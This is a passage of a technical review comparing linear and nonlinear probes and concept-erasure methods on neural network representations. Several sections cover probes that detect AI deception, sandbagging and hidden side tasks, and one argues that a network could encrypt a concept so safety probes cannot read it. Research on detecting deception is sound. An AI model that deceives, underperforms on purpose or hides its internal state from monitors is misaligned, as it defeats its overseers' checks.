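in all four cases. Two ReLU units compute each absolute value, so four units are enough to make b linearly readable again.

The crossed clouds from the earlier catalogue of geometries behave similarly, though without such exact numbers. A single unit that computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂) outputs 0.76 on average for the cloud along h₂ = h₁ and 0.25 for the other. The unit turns a difference in covariance into a difference in means, which a linear probe can detect.

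Networks need no special training to acquire the product. Fel and colleagues built a small network with one ReLU layer before the erased vectors and another after them. When the network's weights were random, a linear probe found nothing after the erasure, but an MLP probe explained 94 to 95% of the concept's variance. When they removed the second ReLU layer, leaving only a linear readout, an MLP probe could still read the concept, but the network could not use it.

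The match with DINOv2 is less exact. DINOv2 uses GELU, a smoothed form of ReLU, and Fel and colleagues say their measurements show that the background is encoded in the covariance, but not that the code is the same as in their small network. A linear probe can recover the background two layers later, so it has become linearly readable again, but this does not show that the network bases its answers on it.

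### Recovery without a ReLU layer

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports an even faster recovery. The erased concept was a continuous measure of how spread out an object in the sky looks. A linear probe on the output of the model's first block explained 90.3% of the measure's variance before erasure and practically none when refitted after LEACE. Immediately after the second block's attention step, a linear probe explained 90.9%, compared with 91.2% in the unaltered model. The recovery was slightly less complete at the end of the encoder, where the figures were 91.3% and 93.6%.

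The ReLU-like part of a block cannot be responsible here, because it comes after attention. For each position, attention computes a weighted average of vectors from many positions, with weights that depend on products between those vectors. Attention could therefore decode a product much as a ReLU layer does. It could also bring in information from other positions, if the eraser left some there.

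Amnesic probing that erases a concept at only one layer is hard to interpret, because later layers may restore the concept. *LEACE* describes such an experiment with part of speech in BERT, which has 12 layers. Erasing it at any single layer up to the eighth barely changed word prediction, which worsened most when the erasure was at layer 11. *LEACE* concludes that part of speech has its effect mainly at layer 11. But the layers after an early erasure may have restored the concept, while an erasure at layer 11 left almost no layers to do so. A small effect at an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use the concept there.

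### Erasing a concept at every layer

One response is to erase the concept again at each layer. *LEACE* proposed this in 2023 under the name "concept scrubbing". Fitting an eraser for every layer of the unaltered network and switching them all on together may not work, because an edit at one layer changes the vectors at all later ones. Concept scrubbing fits the erasers in order:

1. Collect the vectors that enter the first layer and fit LEACE to them.
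2. Apply the eraser and pass the edited vectors through the layer.
3. Fit a new eraser to the vectors that come out, apply it, and continue in the same way to the last layer.

INLP was unsuitable for this, because its excess removal, repeated at each layer, would have turned the model's output into gibberish.

The experiment removed part-of-speech information from two families of language models, LLaMA and Pythia. It used about four million tokens to fit the erasers and about four million more to measure how well the models predicted text. The table gives the loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. SAL is an older method that also makes the class means equal but ignores correlations between coordinates. The last column gives the loss from predicting each token by its overall frequency, without using context.

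| Model | Unaltered | Random directions erased | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
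| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Erasing the same number of random directions had little effect, so *LEACE* concludes that these models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size does not measure that reliance. Linear probes cannot recover part of speech after either LEACE or SAL, yet the models' losses under the two methods differ by 0.6 to 1.5 bits. *LEACE* takes this as a sign that SAL also damages other information, and the LEACE method may do so to a lesser extent. After LEACE, three of the four Pythia models did worse than a table of token frequencies would. A model that lacked only grammatical categories should still beat such a table, so the edits probably also gave the later layers vectors unlike any in training.

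A small loss would not have shown that a model ignores the concept, either. Scrubbing removes the linear signal from each layer's input, but the layer is nonlinear. In the small example with a and b, a layer that receives the scrubbed vectors can recompute b internally and pass on the product ab, which might represent whether a bird matches its background. The next eraser does not remove ab, because ab has no covariance with b.

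*LEACE* suggested using concept scrubbing during training, but left open whether networks would then learn to encode the concept in an entirely nonlinear way. Fel and colleagues have since found that training a network under linear erasure can cause this.

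## Are nonlinear probes more reliable than linear ones?

An MLP can compute any linear score, and it can also read a concept that a network encodes as a magnitude or a product. But it has many more weights to fit to the same labelled examples. On a vector of 4,096 coordinates, an MLP with one hidden layer of 128 units has 524,545 weights, about 128 times as many as a linear probe. With too few examples, the extra weights can make the MLP less accurate than the linear probe, even for a concept that only the MLP could represent perfectly.

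### With a few hundred examples

In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) compared probes on small samples. They built sentences from templates and labelled each with one of two social groups, such as men and women. A "marked" sentence contains a word that reveals the group, such as "woman". A neutral sentence uses a word like "person" instead, and its label is random. The "purity" of the data, α, is the share of marked sentences.

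When every sentence was marked, linear probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 in all 24 combinations of six language models and four attributes (gender, race, religion and age). With 300 sentences, of which 30% were marked, they scored between 0.67 and 0.73. Most of this drop is unavoidable. Hai and Li's "purity law" gives the highest AUROC that a probe can reach on such a mixture:

AUROC = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

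Here s is the distance between the centres of the two marked groups, in units of the spread within a group, and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The formula has a term for each kind of positive-negative pair that the AUROC compares:

- Both sentences are marked, with probability α². Their scores differ by s on average, and the positive one is higher with probability Φ(s/√2).
- One sentence is marked and the other is neutral, with probability 2α(1 − α). Neutral sentences lie halfway between the groups, so the average difference is only s/2.
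- Both are neutral, with probability (1 − α)². The ranking is then a coin toss.

At 30% purity, these pairs make up 9%, 42% and 49% of the total. If the groups are far apart, a perfect probe correctly ranks all pairs of the first two kinds and half of the third, so the highest possible AUROC is 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.755. With s = 2, the limit would be 0.647. In the six language models, s was between 8 and 40, so the limit was about 0.755 for each, and the linear probes scored 0.03 to 0.08 below it.

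Hai and Li prove that the law also limits nonlinear probes, assuming that the two marked groups and the neutral sentences form normally distributed clouds of the same shape, with the neutral cloud exactly midway between the other two. The best possible ranking orders vectors by how much more probable they are under one label than the other, and for such clouds a linear score gives the same order. The assumption rules out arrangements like the crossed clouds, where a product of coordinates is informative, so the proof does not show that nonlinear probes are useless in general.

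However, the figure of 0.755 does not depend on the shape of the clouds, because no probe, linear or nonlinear, can do better than chance on a pair of sentences with random labels or be right more than 100% of the time on the other pairs. When the groups are as far apart as they were here, a nonlinear probe can gain at most the remaining 0.03 to 0.08.

In practice, nonlinear probes were usually less reliable than linear ones. Hai and Li tested a kernel classifier and an MLP with one hidden layer in 72 settings: the 24 combinations, each at purities of 10%, 30% and 100%, with 300 sentences each. A "detection" is an AUROC significantly above 0.5.

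| Probe | Median difference from linear probe | Settings with a gain above 0.005 | Detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | | | 69 of 72 |
| Kernel classifier (RBF) | −0.068 | 0 of 72 | 46 of 72 |
| MLP | −0.015 | 4 of 72 | 53 of 72 |

The MLP lost 16 detections, although its median loss in AUROC was small. With 300 sentences, 150 with each label, the significance test requires an AUROC of about 0.58. The AUROC limit at 10% purity is 0.595, so a probe that loses even 0.02 there can miss the concept. At that purity, only 30 of the 300 sentences carry information about the label, and a flexible probe has more ways to fit the random labels of the other 270.

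Hai and Li also simulated a case where a nonlinear probe should have had an advantage. If two groups lie on a sphere, a linear probe can use only the straight-line distance between them, which is shorter than the distance along the surface. But the simulated vectors also had noise that moved them off the sphere, and neither nonlinear probe beat the linear one where the two distances differed most. Even a classifier that was given the exact sphere and measured distances along its surface scored 0.934 in one typical case, compared with 0.933 for the linear probe.

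From these results Hai and Li derive a rule for when a nonlinear probe is worth trying:

1. Estimate s from sentences that are all marked.
2. Use the purity law to calculate the limit for the purity of the actual data.
3. Train a linear probe and compare its AUROC with the limit.
4. Try a nonlinear probe only if the linear one falls measurably short.

The four gains fit the rule fairly well. All of them occurred at 30% purity, and three were in BERT, whose linear probes were furthest below the limit. The linear probe for gender in BERT, for example, scored 0.671. The largest of the four gains was 0.035. But a shortfall can also mean that the linear probe had too few examples, and a nonlinear probe would make that problem worse. At 30% purity every linear probe fell short to some degree, yet the MLP helped in only four of 24 cases, so the rule is better for ruling out nonlinear probes than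 for predicting where they will help.

It also requires neutral text to be unrelated to the label. Hai and Li ensured this with random labels, but natural text doesn't guarantee it. In their neutral sentences about occupations, a linear probe perfectly separated stereotypically male jobs from stereotypically female ones. When they made the labels of neutral sentences follow these stereotypes three quarters of the time, the AUROC at low purity levelled off at 0.64 to 0.69 instead of falling towards 0.5.

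### With more examples

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* found that an MLP probe did slightly better than a linear one at detecting whether medical answers were correct. The probes were trained on 800 statements in textbook prose, one right and one wrong answer to each of 400 questions. They were tested on other questions in four styles: textbook prose, patients' language, clinical notes and colloquial language. At the layer where the linear probe did best, an MLP with 128 hidden units scored 0.037 higher than the linear probe on average across the 16 combinations of four styles and four language models.

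The paper concludes that the MLP adds nothing meaningful, because its gain was within the statistical uncertainty in 15 of the 16 conditions. But overlapping confidence intervals do not show that two probes are equally good, as the paper notes elsewhere. In an earlier version of the evaluation, the MLP's average score was higher in every style, by 0.027 in textbook prose, 0.011 in patients' language, 0.039 in clinical notes and 0.015 in colloquial language. A paired comparison on the same statements would be more sensitive than separate intervals. The results suggest a small gain, and choosing the layer by the linear probe's score may have made it look smaller.

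The gap was wider in a study with about a thousand times as much data. Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, had three small language models answer trivia questions from TriviaQA. The researchers added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained probes on the hidden vector at that word to tell whether the word was right. Each model supplied between 643,000 and 1.22 million training examples, but these all came from the same 20,000 questions.

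On new TriviaQA questions, an MLP with three hidden layers had AUROCs of 0.759, 0.687 and 0.732 for the three models. The best linear probe, linear discriminant analysis (LDA), scored 0.711, 0.610 and 0.632. LDA takes the difference between the class means and corrects it for the covariance of the coordinates. It can do badly when the covariance estimate is poor, and earlier work had suggested that this is why MLPs seem better at detecting false answers. But here there were at least 280 examples per coordinate, and the standard corrections for a poor estimate changed almost nothing. The MLP also beat every linear probe at every layer tested, so a badly fitted linear probe is unlikely to explain the gap.

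### Unfamiliar data

Bhandari and colleagues then applied the same probes, without retraining, to two other sets of questions. HaluEval tests for false answers by language models, and PopQA contains questions about obscure people and things. The simplest linear probe, "difference of means", uses the difference between the class means as its weights.

| Model | Questions | MLP | Logistic regression | LDA | Difference of means |
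|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | HaluEval | 0.745 | 0.667 | 0.703 | 0.616 |
| Gemma-2-2B | PopQA | 0.653 | not significant | 0.558 | not significant |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HaluEval | 0.710 | 0.633 | 0.630 | 0.597 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | PopQA | 0.678 | 0.649 | 0.661 | 0.589 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HaluEval | 0.678 | 0.612 | 0.643 | 0.671 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | PopQA | 0.573 | 0.591 | 0.595 | 0.672 |

The MLP has the highest score in five of the six rows. Its average lead over LDA, the best linear method on TriviaQA, falls by almost half, from 0.075 on TriviaQA to 0.041 on PopQA. In the last row, all three linear probes beat the MLP, and the difference of means beats it by almost 0.1. This was not predictable from the TriviaQA results, where the difference of means scored only 0.541 for that model. The PopQA labels are also less reliable, because the models often asked what an ambiguous question meant,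 and the automatic grading counted these replies as wrong answers.

Bhandari and colleagues conclude that a single linear direction misses part of the models' information about correctness, but their choice of label could also explain the result. The probe has to predict whether the added word agrees with the answer's correctness, which is an exclusive-or problem like the earlier one about subjects and verbs. A linear probe might fail at this even if it could read both correctness and the added word perfectly.

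The linear probes did better than chance, so the networks must have made agreement partly linearly decodable by that point. An MLP can compute the rest itself, as in the earlier example of a network that multiplies two numbers. The MLP's advantage over the linear probes is therefore weak evidence that the models encode correctness nonlinearly. A better test would train linear probes on correctness at the same position.

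Bhandari and colleagues chose the agreement label so that a probe could not succeed by using features of the answer alone, such as its length. In some cases, the choice of label mattered at least as much as the type of probe. An MLP trained directly on correctness, using the last token of the answer, scored 0.769 on TriviaQA for Gemma but only 0.654 on HaluEval, where LDA with the agreement label scored 0.703. The two experiments used different tokens, so the label may not account for the whole difference.

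On medical questions, the simplest linear probe, a difference of means, was the most robust to an unfamiliar style. When fitted on textbook prose, it lost an average of 0.075 in the other three styles, compared with 0.095 for logistic regression. On clinical notes, the hardest style, it scored 0.070 higher than logistic regression. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* attributes this to logistic regression overfitting to textbook prose. Changing the question set lowered scores more than changing the style. The logistic probe lost 0.12 on one other set of medical exam questions and 0.21 on another, several times the average difference between it and the MLP.

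### When the direction fails and when the representation fails

A linear probe can fail on new data even if a different linear probe would succeed. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained linear probes on honest and deceptive role-playing responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then tested them on three other kinds of deception. The AUROC was 0.706 on reports about insider trading, 0.606 on deliberate underperformance, and 0.874 when the model had to confirm or deny insider trading. Linear probes trained on the new data scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so all three kinds of deception were linearly readable.

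Yoo and Skapars then split the training vectors into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the vectors vary along them. They searched for the components that transfer best and needed only 8 to 15 of them. Probes restricted to these components, with weights still learned from the role-playing data, scored 0.929 on the insider trading reports and 0.832 on deliberate underperformance. The search used labelled examples of the new data, so these scores show what is possible and are not a fair estimate of performance on unseen data.

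In this case, the training data was not enough to identify the direction that transfers. A nonlinear probe could have fit the same data with an even larger set of rules. But Yoo and Skapars tested only linear probes, so we don't know whether an MLP would have transferred better or worse.

The components that vary most are not necessarily the ones that transfer. In both harder cases, taking the same number of components in order of variation did far worse than the search. Bhandari and colleagues found something similar. With only the 64 leading components out of 2,304, their MLP for Gemma kept 85% of its advantage over chance on TriviaQA but only 56% on PopQA.

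In other cases the representation itself gets worse. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, changing the word order, translating them or negating them. They trained new probes on each altered set, so a lower score could not be due to a probe direction failing to transfer. They measured how unfamiliar the altered statements were using perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a language model.

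On simple factual statements in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a linear probe and a three-layer nonlinear probe both started with AUROCs of at least 0.96. Both declined as perplexity rose, with standardised slopes of −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.46 for the nonlinear one. The paper elsewhere gives −0.43 for the nonlinear probe too, so the difference means little. If the alterations had only made a linear representation of truth nonlinear, the nonlinear probe should have declined less. More likely, the representation became less distinct, although the nonlinear probe would also have declined if the representation had become too complicated for it to detect.

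Levinstein and Herrmann found that nonlinear truth probes trained on ordinary statements fail on negated ones. Haller and colleagues later found that a nonlinear probe trained on negated statements did as well as one trained on the originals. They conclude that the representation is robust to negation and that the earlier failures came from the trained probe. Nonlinear probes can therefore fail to transfer in the same way as linear ones.

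### Larger models and longer inputs

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared four probe designs on a larger scale. They trained the probes on 152,980 conversations, labelled by whether the model's last answer contained a statement it knew to be false. They tested the probes on language models that used software tools and sometimes pursued a hidden second task. Most of the training conversations did not resemble this setting. The last column gives the AUROC for Kimi K3, the model on which the designs differed most.

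| Probe | Input | Method | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | last token | average of linear probes from separate layers | 0.89 |
| MLP ensemble | last token | average of MLPs from separate layers | 0.94 |
| Covariance probe | all tokens of the last question and answer | linear classifier on averages and products | 0.98 |
| Axial probe | all tokens of the last question and answer | small transformer | 0.98 |

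The first two designs take the same vectors as input and differ only in what they can compute, so the gain of 0.05 is a fair measure of what nonlinearity adds. The other two also use more tokens and combine layers, and either change could explain the further gain of 0.04.

On all the larger models except Kimi K3, the four designs scored within 0.05 of each other. They also did about equally well at recognising politically motivated falsehoods, with AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. In a third test, a hint had led the model to change its answer, and the model then denied or admitted that outside help had made a difference. The two probes with longer inputs consistently did better on this test than the single-token MLP and the linear probe. For this concept, the probe's input seems to matter more than whether the probe is nonlinear.

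### Data size, layer and concept

These studies reach different conclusions about whether an MLP helps. The table lists how much better an MLP does than a linear probe, which is LDA in the third row.

| What the probe predicts | Training data | MLP's lead on familiar data | MLP's lead on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social group | 300 sentences | −0.015 (median) | |
| Correctness of medical answers | 800 statements | 0.027 | 0.011 to 0.039 |
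| Agreement of an added word with correctness | at least 643,000 examples | 0.048 to 0.100 | −0.022 to 0.095 |
| Knowing falsehoods | 152,980 conversations | | 0.05 on Kimi K3 |

The number of training examples explains much of the pattern. In the medical experiment, the MLP for Llama-3-8B had about 650 weights for each training statement, so only early stopping and a penalty on large weights kept it from memorising them. Bhandari and colleagues' MLP for Gemma had about one weight per example. Hollinsworth and colleagues varied the amount of data from about 3,000 conversations to the full set, and their probes were still improving when they reached the full set. But the table's rows also differ in concept and network, so the table alone cannot prove that data size is the cause.

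The choice of layer affects results as much as the type of probe does. Hai and Li found that the last layer was never the best for a linear probe when 30% of sentences were marked. In GPT-2 Small and BERT, moving from the last layer to the best one raised the AUROC by 0.009 to 0.06, while the largest gain from any MLP in their experiments was 0.035. On the medical questions, the average loss from textbook prose to other styles was 0.095 when the experimenters chose the best layer for each style, but 0.160 when they chose it using textbook prose alone. Someone who compares an MLP at its best layer with a linear probe at a poor one could easily mistake the effect of the layer for an effect of nonlinearity.

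The choice of layer does not explain the MLP's lead on TriviaQA, which appeared at every layer. It may have contributed to the reversal for Qwen on PopQA. Each probe used the layer where it had done best on TriviaQA, which was layer 20 for the MLP and layer 11 for the linear probes.

Whether a nonlinear probe helps also depends on the concept. It adds little for a word such as "woman", which a linear probe can already detect well. Agreement between two features is easier to detect with a probe that can multiply them. For the truth of altered statements, linear and nonlinear probes showed no clear difference. A nonlinear probe is therefore most promising when examples are plentiful and the concept is a combination of features, but its success may then come from the probe's own computation.

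### A worst case in which no probe generalises

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that, in the worst case, even an expressive probe with plenty of data can miss a concept because it fails to generalize, not because it lacks expressive power. A large enough MLP can memorise any training set, but there are rules that no efficient procedure can learn to apply to new inputs.

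The argument assumes that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can invert it except with negligible probability. Much of cryptography depends on this assumption, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP. If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom functions. A pseudorandom function F has a secret key k, and without the key no efficient algorithm can tell its outputs from random ones.

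Suppose an input x has the concept when the first bit of F_k(x) is 1. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Assume that an efficient procedure learns from labelled inputs and predicts the concept on new inputs with an accuracy noticeably above 50%.
2. Replace F_k by a truly random function. The label of each new input is now a fresh coin toss, so no procedure can predict it more than 50% of the time on average.
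3. Running the procedure and checking its accuracy would therefore tell F_k from a random function, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function.

An MLP with the right weights could compute F_k exactly, but if the assumption is true, training cannot find those weights in a reasonable time, however many layers the MLP has. The assumption also makes the concept hard on typical inputs, not just on a few unusual ones.

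Haralambiev extends the result from inputs to hidden representations, arguing that a network can compute its hidden vectors efficiently from the input. This extension does not hold in general, because the network's weights may contain the key. For example, a network that computes F_k(x) and stores the first bit in one coordinate meets Haralambiev's condition, but a linear probe can recover the concept perfectly. The proof fails at the third step because someone without the key could not produce the hidden vectors that the probe needs.

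The conclusion can still hold at a particular layer if the network encrypts the concept there. Suppose the concept c is either 0 or 1, and the layer stores a string r that is unrelated to c and different for every input. The layer also stores a bit that equals c when the first bit of F_k(r) is 0 and 1 − c when it is 1. No efficient probe could learn to read c from that layer, though a later layer with the key k could recover it. If the network's answer depends on c, the concept must become readable again by the time the network answers.

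There is no evidence that ordinary training produces codes of this kind. Haralambiev says it is an open question how complex a rule trained networks follow, and accepts that nonlinear probes may succeed where linear ones fail if the rules are simpler. But an unsuitable learner can fail on even a simple rule. In the earlier example, a Gaussian kernel almost entirely failed to detect the product of fifty random signs, although an algorithm that solves linear equations modulo 2 could learn it from a little over fifty examples.

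## When does a linear probe succeed by reading the wrong thing?

A probe can score well on new examples by detecting a different property that tends to occur with the concept. If the two also tend to occur together in the test examples, the score won't reveal the error. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) deliberately produced such a case in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They trained a network to tell whether one sentence contradicts another, using only pairs without negation words such as "no" and "never", so that the network could not learn to rely on negation. Then they trained a linear probe to detect negation words from the network's hidden vectors.

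The probe's accuracy on negation was about 50% when contradiction and negation were unrelated in its data. Its accuracy rose when the experimenters chose pairs in which the two occurred together more often, because contradiction then predicted negation. They measure this link by κ, the share of examples on which the two labels agree, so 0.5 means no link and 1 means the labels are identical. A probe that uses only contradiction, and detects it without error, predicts negation with accuracy κ.

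### The widest margin

In that experiment, the probe gained accuracy by using the wrong feature. Kumar and colleagues also prove that a probe may use a correlated feature even when the concept's own feature already separates the classes perfectly, so the correlated feature cannot improve accuracy.

The lemma is about maximum-margin classifiers, such as support vector machines, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest points. Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights approaches the same boundary if it trains long enough on separable data.

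Suppose the first coordinate of a representation holds the concept and the second holds some other feature. The positive examples are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the negative ones are (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The sign of the first coordinate gives every label correctly, while the sign of the second is right half the time. A probe that uses only the first coordinate has a margin of 1, the distance from its boundary to (1, 1) and (−1, −1). If its weights turn by an angle θ to (cos θ, sin θ), the distances of the two positive points become:

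- for (1, 1): cos θ + sin θ
- for (3, −1): 3 cos θ − sin θ

At 10 degrees the two distances are 1.16 and 2.78, so the margin is already wider. It is widest at 45 degrees, where both distances equal √2, or about 1.41. The maximum-margin probe therefore weights the two coordinates equally.

The general proof uses the same small turn. For a point at the margin, the turn reduces its distance from the boundary by an amount proportional to 1 − cos θ, which is about θ²/2. If the second feature has the right sign for that point, it adds an amount proportional to sin θ, which is about θ. For a small enough angle, the gain is larger than the loss. Points further from the boundary can lose some distance and still lie outside the margin, so the second feature only has to match the label on the points nearest the clean boundary and can be wrong elsewhere, as it is for (3, −1).

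In this example, the second coordinate helps the probe by cancelling unwanted variation in the first. The first coordinate equals twice the label, minus the second coordinate, so the two add up to 2 for every positive example and −2 for every negative one. Least-squares regression also gives them equal weight. The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, so its large weight doesn't show that it predicts the concept by itself. The probe can misclassify new data that break this pattern. For example, an input at (1, −2) has the concept but gets a score of −1.

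### Projecting out a slanted direction

When a probe is slanted, INLP projects out a slanted direction. The table shows the effect on the four points and compares it with mean projection.

| Label | Original | One INLP round | Two INLP rounds | Mean projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| +1 | (3, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |
| −1 | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |
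| −1 | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

After one round, the concept is still present, since a threshold on the first coordinate classifies three of the four points correctly. The average of the second coordinate, which was 0 in both classes, is now −1 for positive examples and 1 for negative ones. A classifier for another task that uses only the second coordinate therefore did not depend on the concept before the projection but does afterwards. The second round removes the remaining direction, which leaves nothing of the representation.

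Mean projection and LEACE avoid both problems here because the class means differ only in the first coordinate. This is the best answer to the lemma from later erasure methods, which take their direction from averages instead of a classifier's weights. It works only if the second feature has equal class means. If that feature correlates with the concept, its class means differ too, and any method that makes the concept linearly guarded has to alter that feature.

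Kumar and colleagues also prove a result about adversaries trained jointly with the main task. Suppose the first coordinate decides the main task, the second is the concept to hide, and a linear layer compresses both into one number. If the layer passes on only the first coordinate, the task margin is 1. If it passes on the sum of the two divided by √2, the margin widens to √2. An adversary predicting the concept from this number still scores 50%, because each value occurs equally often with and without the concept. Yet the number now depends on the concept's coordinate, since changing (1, 1) to (1, −1) lowers it from √2 to 0. Training for a wide task margin can therefore favour a layer that uses the concept, and the adversary will not detect this.

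### Experiments with clean classifiers

The proofs assume that the two features have separate coordinates and that the encoder is fixed. To test the conclusions without these assumptions, Kumar and colleagues trained "clean" classifiers on data where the concept never varied, so erasing it should have had no effect. They then ran INLP on data with different values of κ.

| Main task | Concept to erase | Clean classifier's accuracy after INLP |
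|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words | about 50%, unless κ = 0.5 |
| Does a tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | below 60%, unless κ = 0.5 |
| Is a tweet positive or negative? | Author's race | below 60%, unless κ = 0.5 |
| Does an artificial sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length | 50% for every κ |

Accuracy fell faster when κ was higher. Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. When accuracy began to fall on the artificial sentences with κ = 0.8, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it did before any erasure.

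Joint adversarial training did little better. The experimenters measured how much a classifier relied on the concept by comparing its accuracy with a clean classifier's on examples where the usual pairing of labels does not hold. Adversarial training reduced the reliance on negation but left it well above zero. It made no significant difference on either set of tweets. On the artificial sentences, ordinary training had produced no reliance on length, but adversarial training introduced some.

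These 2022 experiments used RoBERTa and simple word vectors, and covered only INLP and gradient reversal. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any removal method based on a probing classifier will fail in similar ways.

### Inferring use from damage

In amnesic probing, a concept is erased and a drop in the network's performance is taken as evidence that the network was using it. The clean classifiers did not use the concept, by construction, yet erasing it with INLP ruined their performance. Amnesic probing would therefore have wrongly indicated that they used it.

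The control with random directions does not catch this mistake, because a random direction in a 768-dimensional space barely overlaps with the features that correlate with the concept.

As a second control, Elazar and colleagues restored the erased information by attaching a 32-number code for the concept's true label to each erased vector and retraining the output layer. If performance returns, they conclude that losing the concept is enough to explain the damage. For coarse part of speech, BERT's word prediction accuracy recovered from 61.9% to 97.3%. For syntactic dependency, it recovered only from 7.1% to 73.8%, compared with 94.1% originally, so INLP must have removed other information too. Part of any recovery comes from the retraining, since adding labels to unaltered vectors also raised accuracy by three to four points.

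Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated this control with LEACE. The table gives word-prediction accuracy, which started at 94.1%.

| Concept | After LEACE | After random removal | Labels returned after LEACE | Labels returned after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency | 86.8% | 93.7% | 96.6% | 87.1% |
| Part of speech, fine | 71.0% | 94.0% | 96.8% | 92.2% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 90.2% | 94.0% | 96.8% | 96.6% |

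LEACE passes both controls for all three concepts, which answers the complaint that erasure destroys too much. Correlated features are still a problem, because returning a concept's label also returns information about whatever the label predicts. With κ = 0.9, a retrained classifier could use the returned label to get the main task right 90% of the time, even if the original network had never used the concept.

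A similar problem may affect part of speech in BERT. LEACE lowered accuracy on determiners from 88% to 21% but did not lower it on nouns or verbs. English has few determiners, so the direction that separates them from other words probably also carries much of what identifies "the" and "a". Some of the drop may therefore come from losing the word's identity rather than its grammatical class.

### Probing within each task class

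A probe cannot use the main task as a shortcut if every example it sees has the same task label. Pont and Garth use this idea to measure what they call "oracle-conditioned" leakage. They group the examples by true task label, train a separate linear probe for the concept in each group, and test each probe on new examples with the same task label. They then compute balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on examples with and without the concept. Leakage is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so 0% is chance and 100% is perfect.

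The test is especially useful after erasure, which can leave a concept readable within each class, as with the chest tubes. Suppose a representation stores the task label t and the concept label z in separate coordinates, each as +1 or −1, and the two labels agree on 90% of examples. LEACE makes the second coordinate constant and turns the first into t − 0.8z. The first coordinate now averages 0 for both values of z, so the concept is linearly guarded. But among examples with t = 1, that coordinate is 0.2 when z is 1 and 1.8 when z is −1. A probe trained on only these examples identifies the concept without error.

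Pont and Garth found the same pattern in real representations from an image network and BERT. After LEACE, ordinary linear leakage was below 10% on every data set. The table gives the leakage within task classes. For the last column, they first applied their own method, which trains a small network to disentangle the concept from the task.

| Task | Concept | Unaltered | LEACE | Disentangled, then LEACE |
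|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird or waterbird | Background | 85.7% | 72.4% | 60.8% |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 98.6% | 95.1% | 95.8% |
| Tweet with or without a mention | Dialect | 61.8% | 38.1% | 30.4% |
| Toxic comment or not | Gender or sexual orientation mentioned | 51.9% | 33.4% | 10.2% |

A leakage of 95.1% corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 97.5%, so even after LEACE, anyone who knew the person's profession could still predict gender almost every time. This is far more leakage than for the chest tubes.

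In the unaltered vectors, leakage within task classes was higher than ordinary leakage on all four data sets. It would have been near zero if the probes had detected background or gender only through the task, so these representations contain information about the concept beyond what the task label provides.

SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE, also requires the edited vectors to keep their covariance with the task. Leakage barely changed, at 72.1% for the birds and 94.6% for the biographies. This is expected because both methods collapse the same direction, and a retrained linear probe can produce the same scores after either.

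The test needs task labels, and it rules out only the shortcut that those labels describe. Some groups are also small. The training data for the bird task contained 1,057 waterbirds on water but only 56 on land, and each vector had 128 coordinates, so a low score there could have meant that the probe had too few examples.

### A feature that never varies in training

Balancing the data does not help when a second feature is the same in every training example. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, describes how such a feature can still mislead a probe if the network gives the exclusive-or of the two features its own direction. Marks found that linear probes on the language model LLaMA-2-13B could read even pointless combinations of this kind, such as whether a statement either starts with "Alice:" or contains "not", but not both.

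Suppose a network stores a concept a, an unrelated feature b, and their exclusive-or x in separate coordinates, each +1 when present and −1 when absent. If b is absent from all the training data, x always equals a, so a linear probe trained to detect a can use either coordinate. If the two coordinates vary equally, the probe weights them equally and computes a + x. When b is present, x equals −a, so the score is always 0 and the probe is no better than chance.

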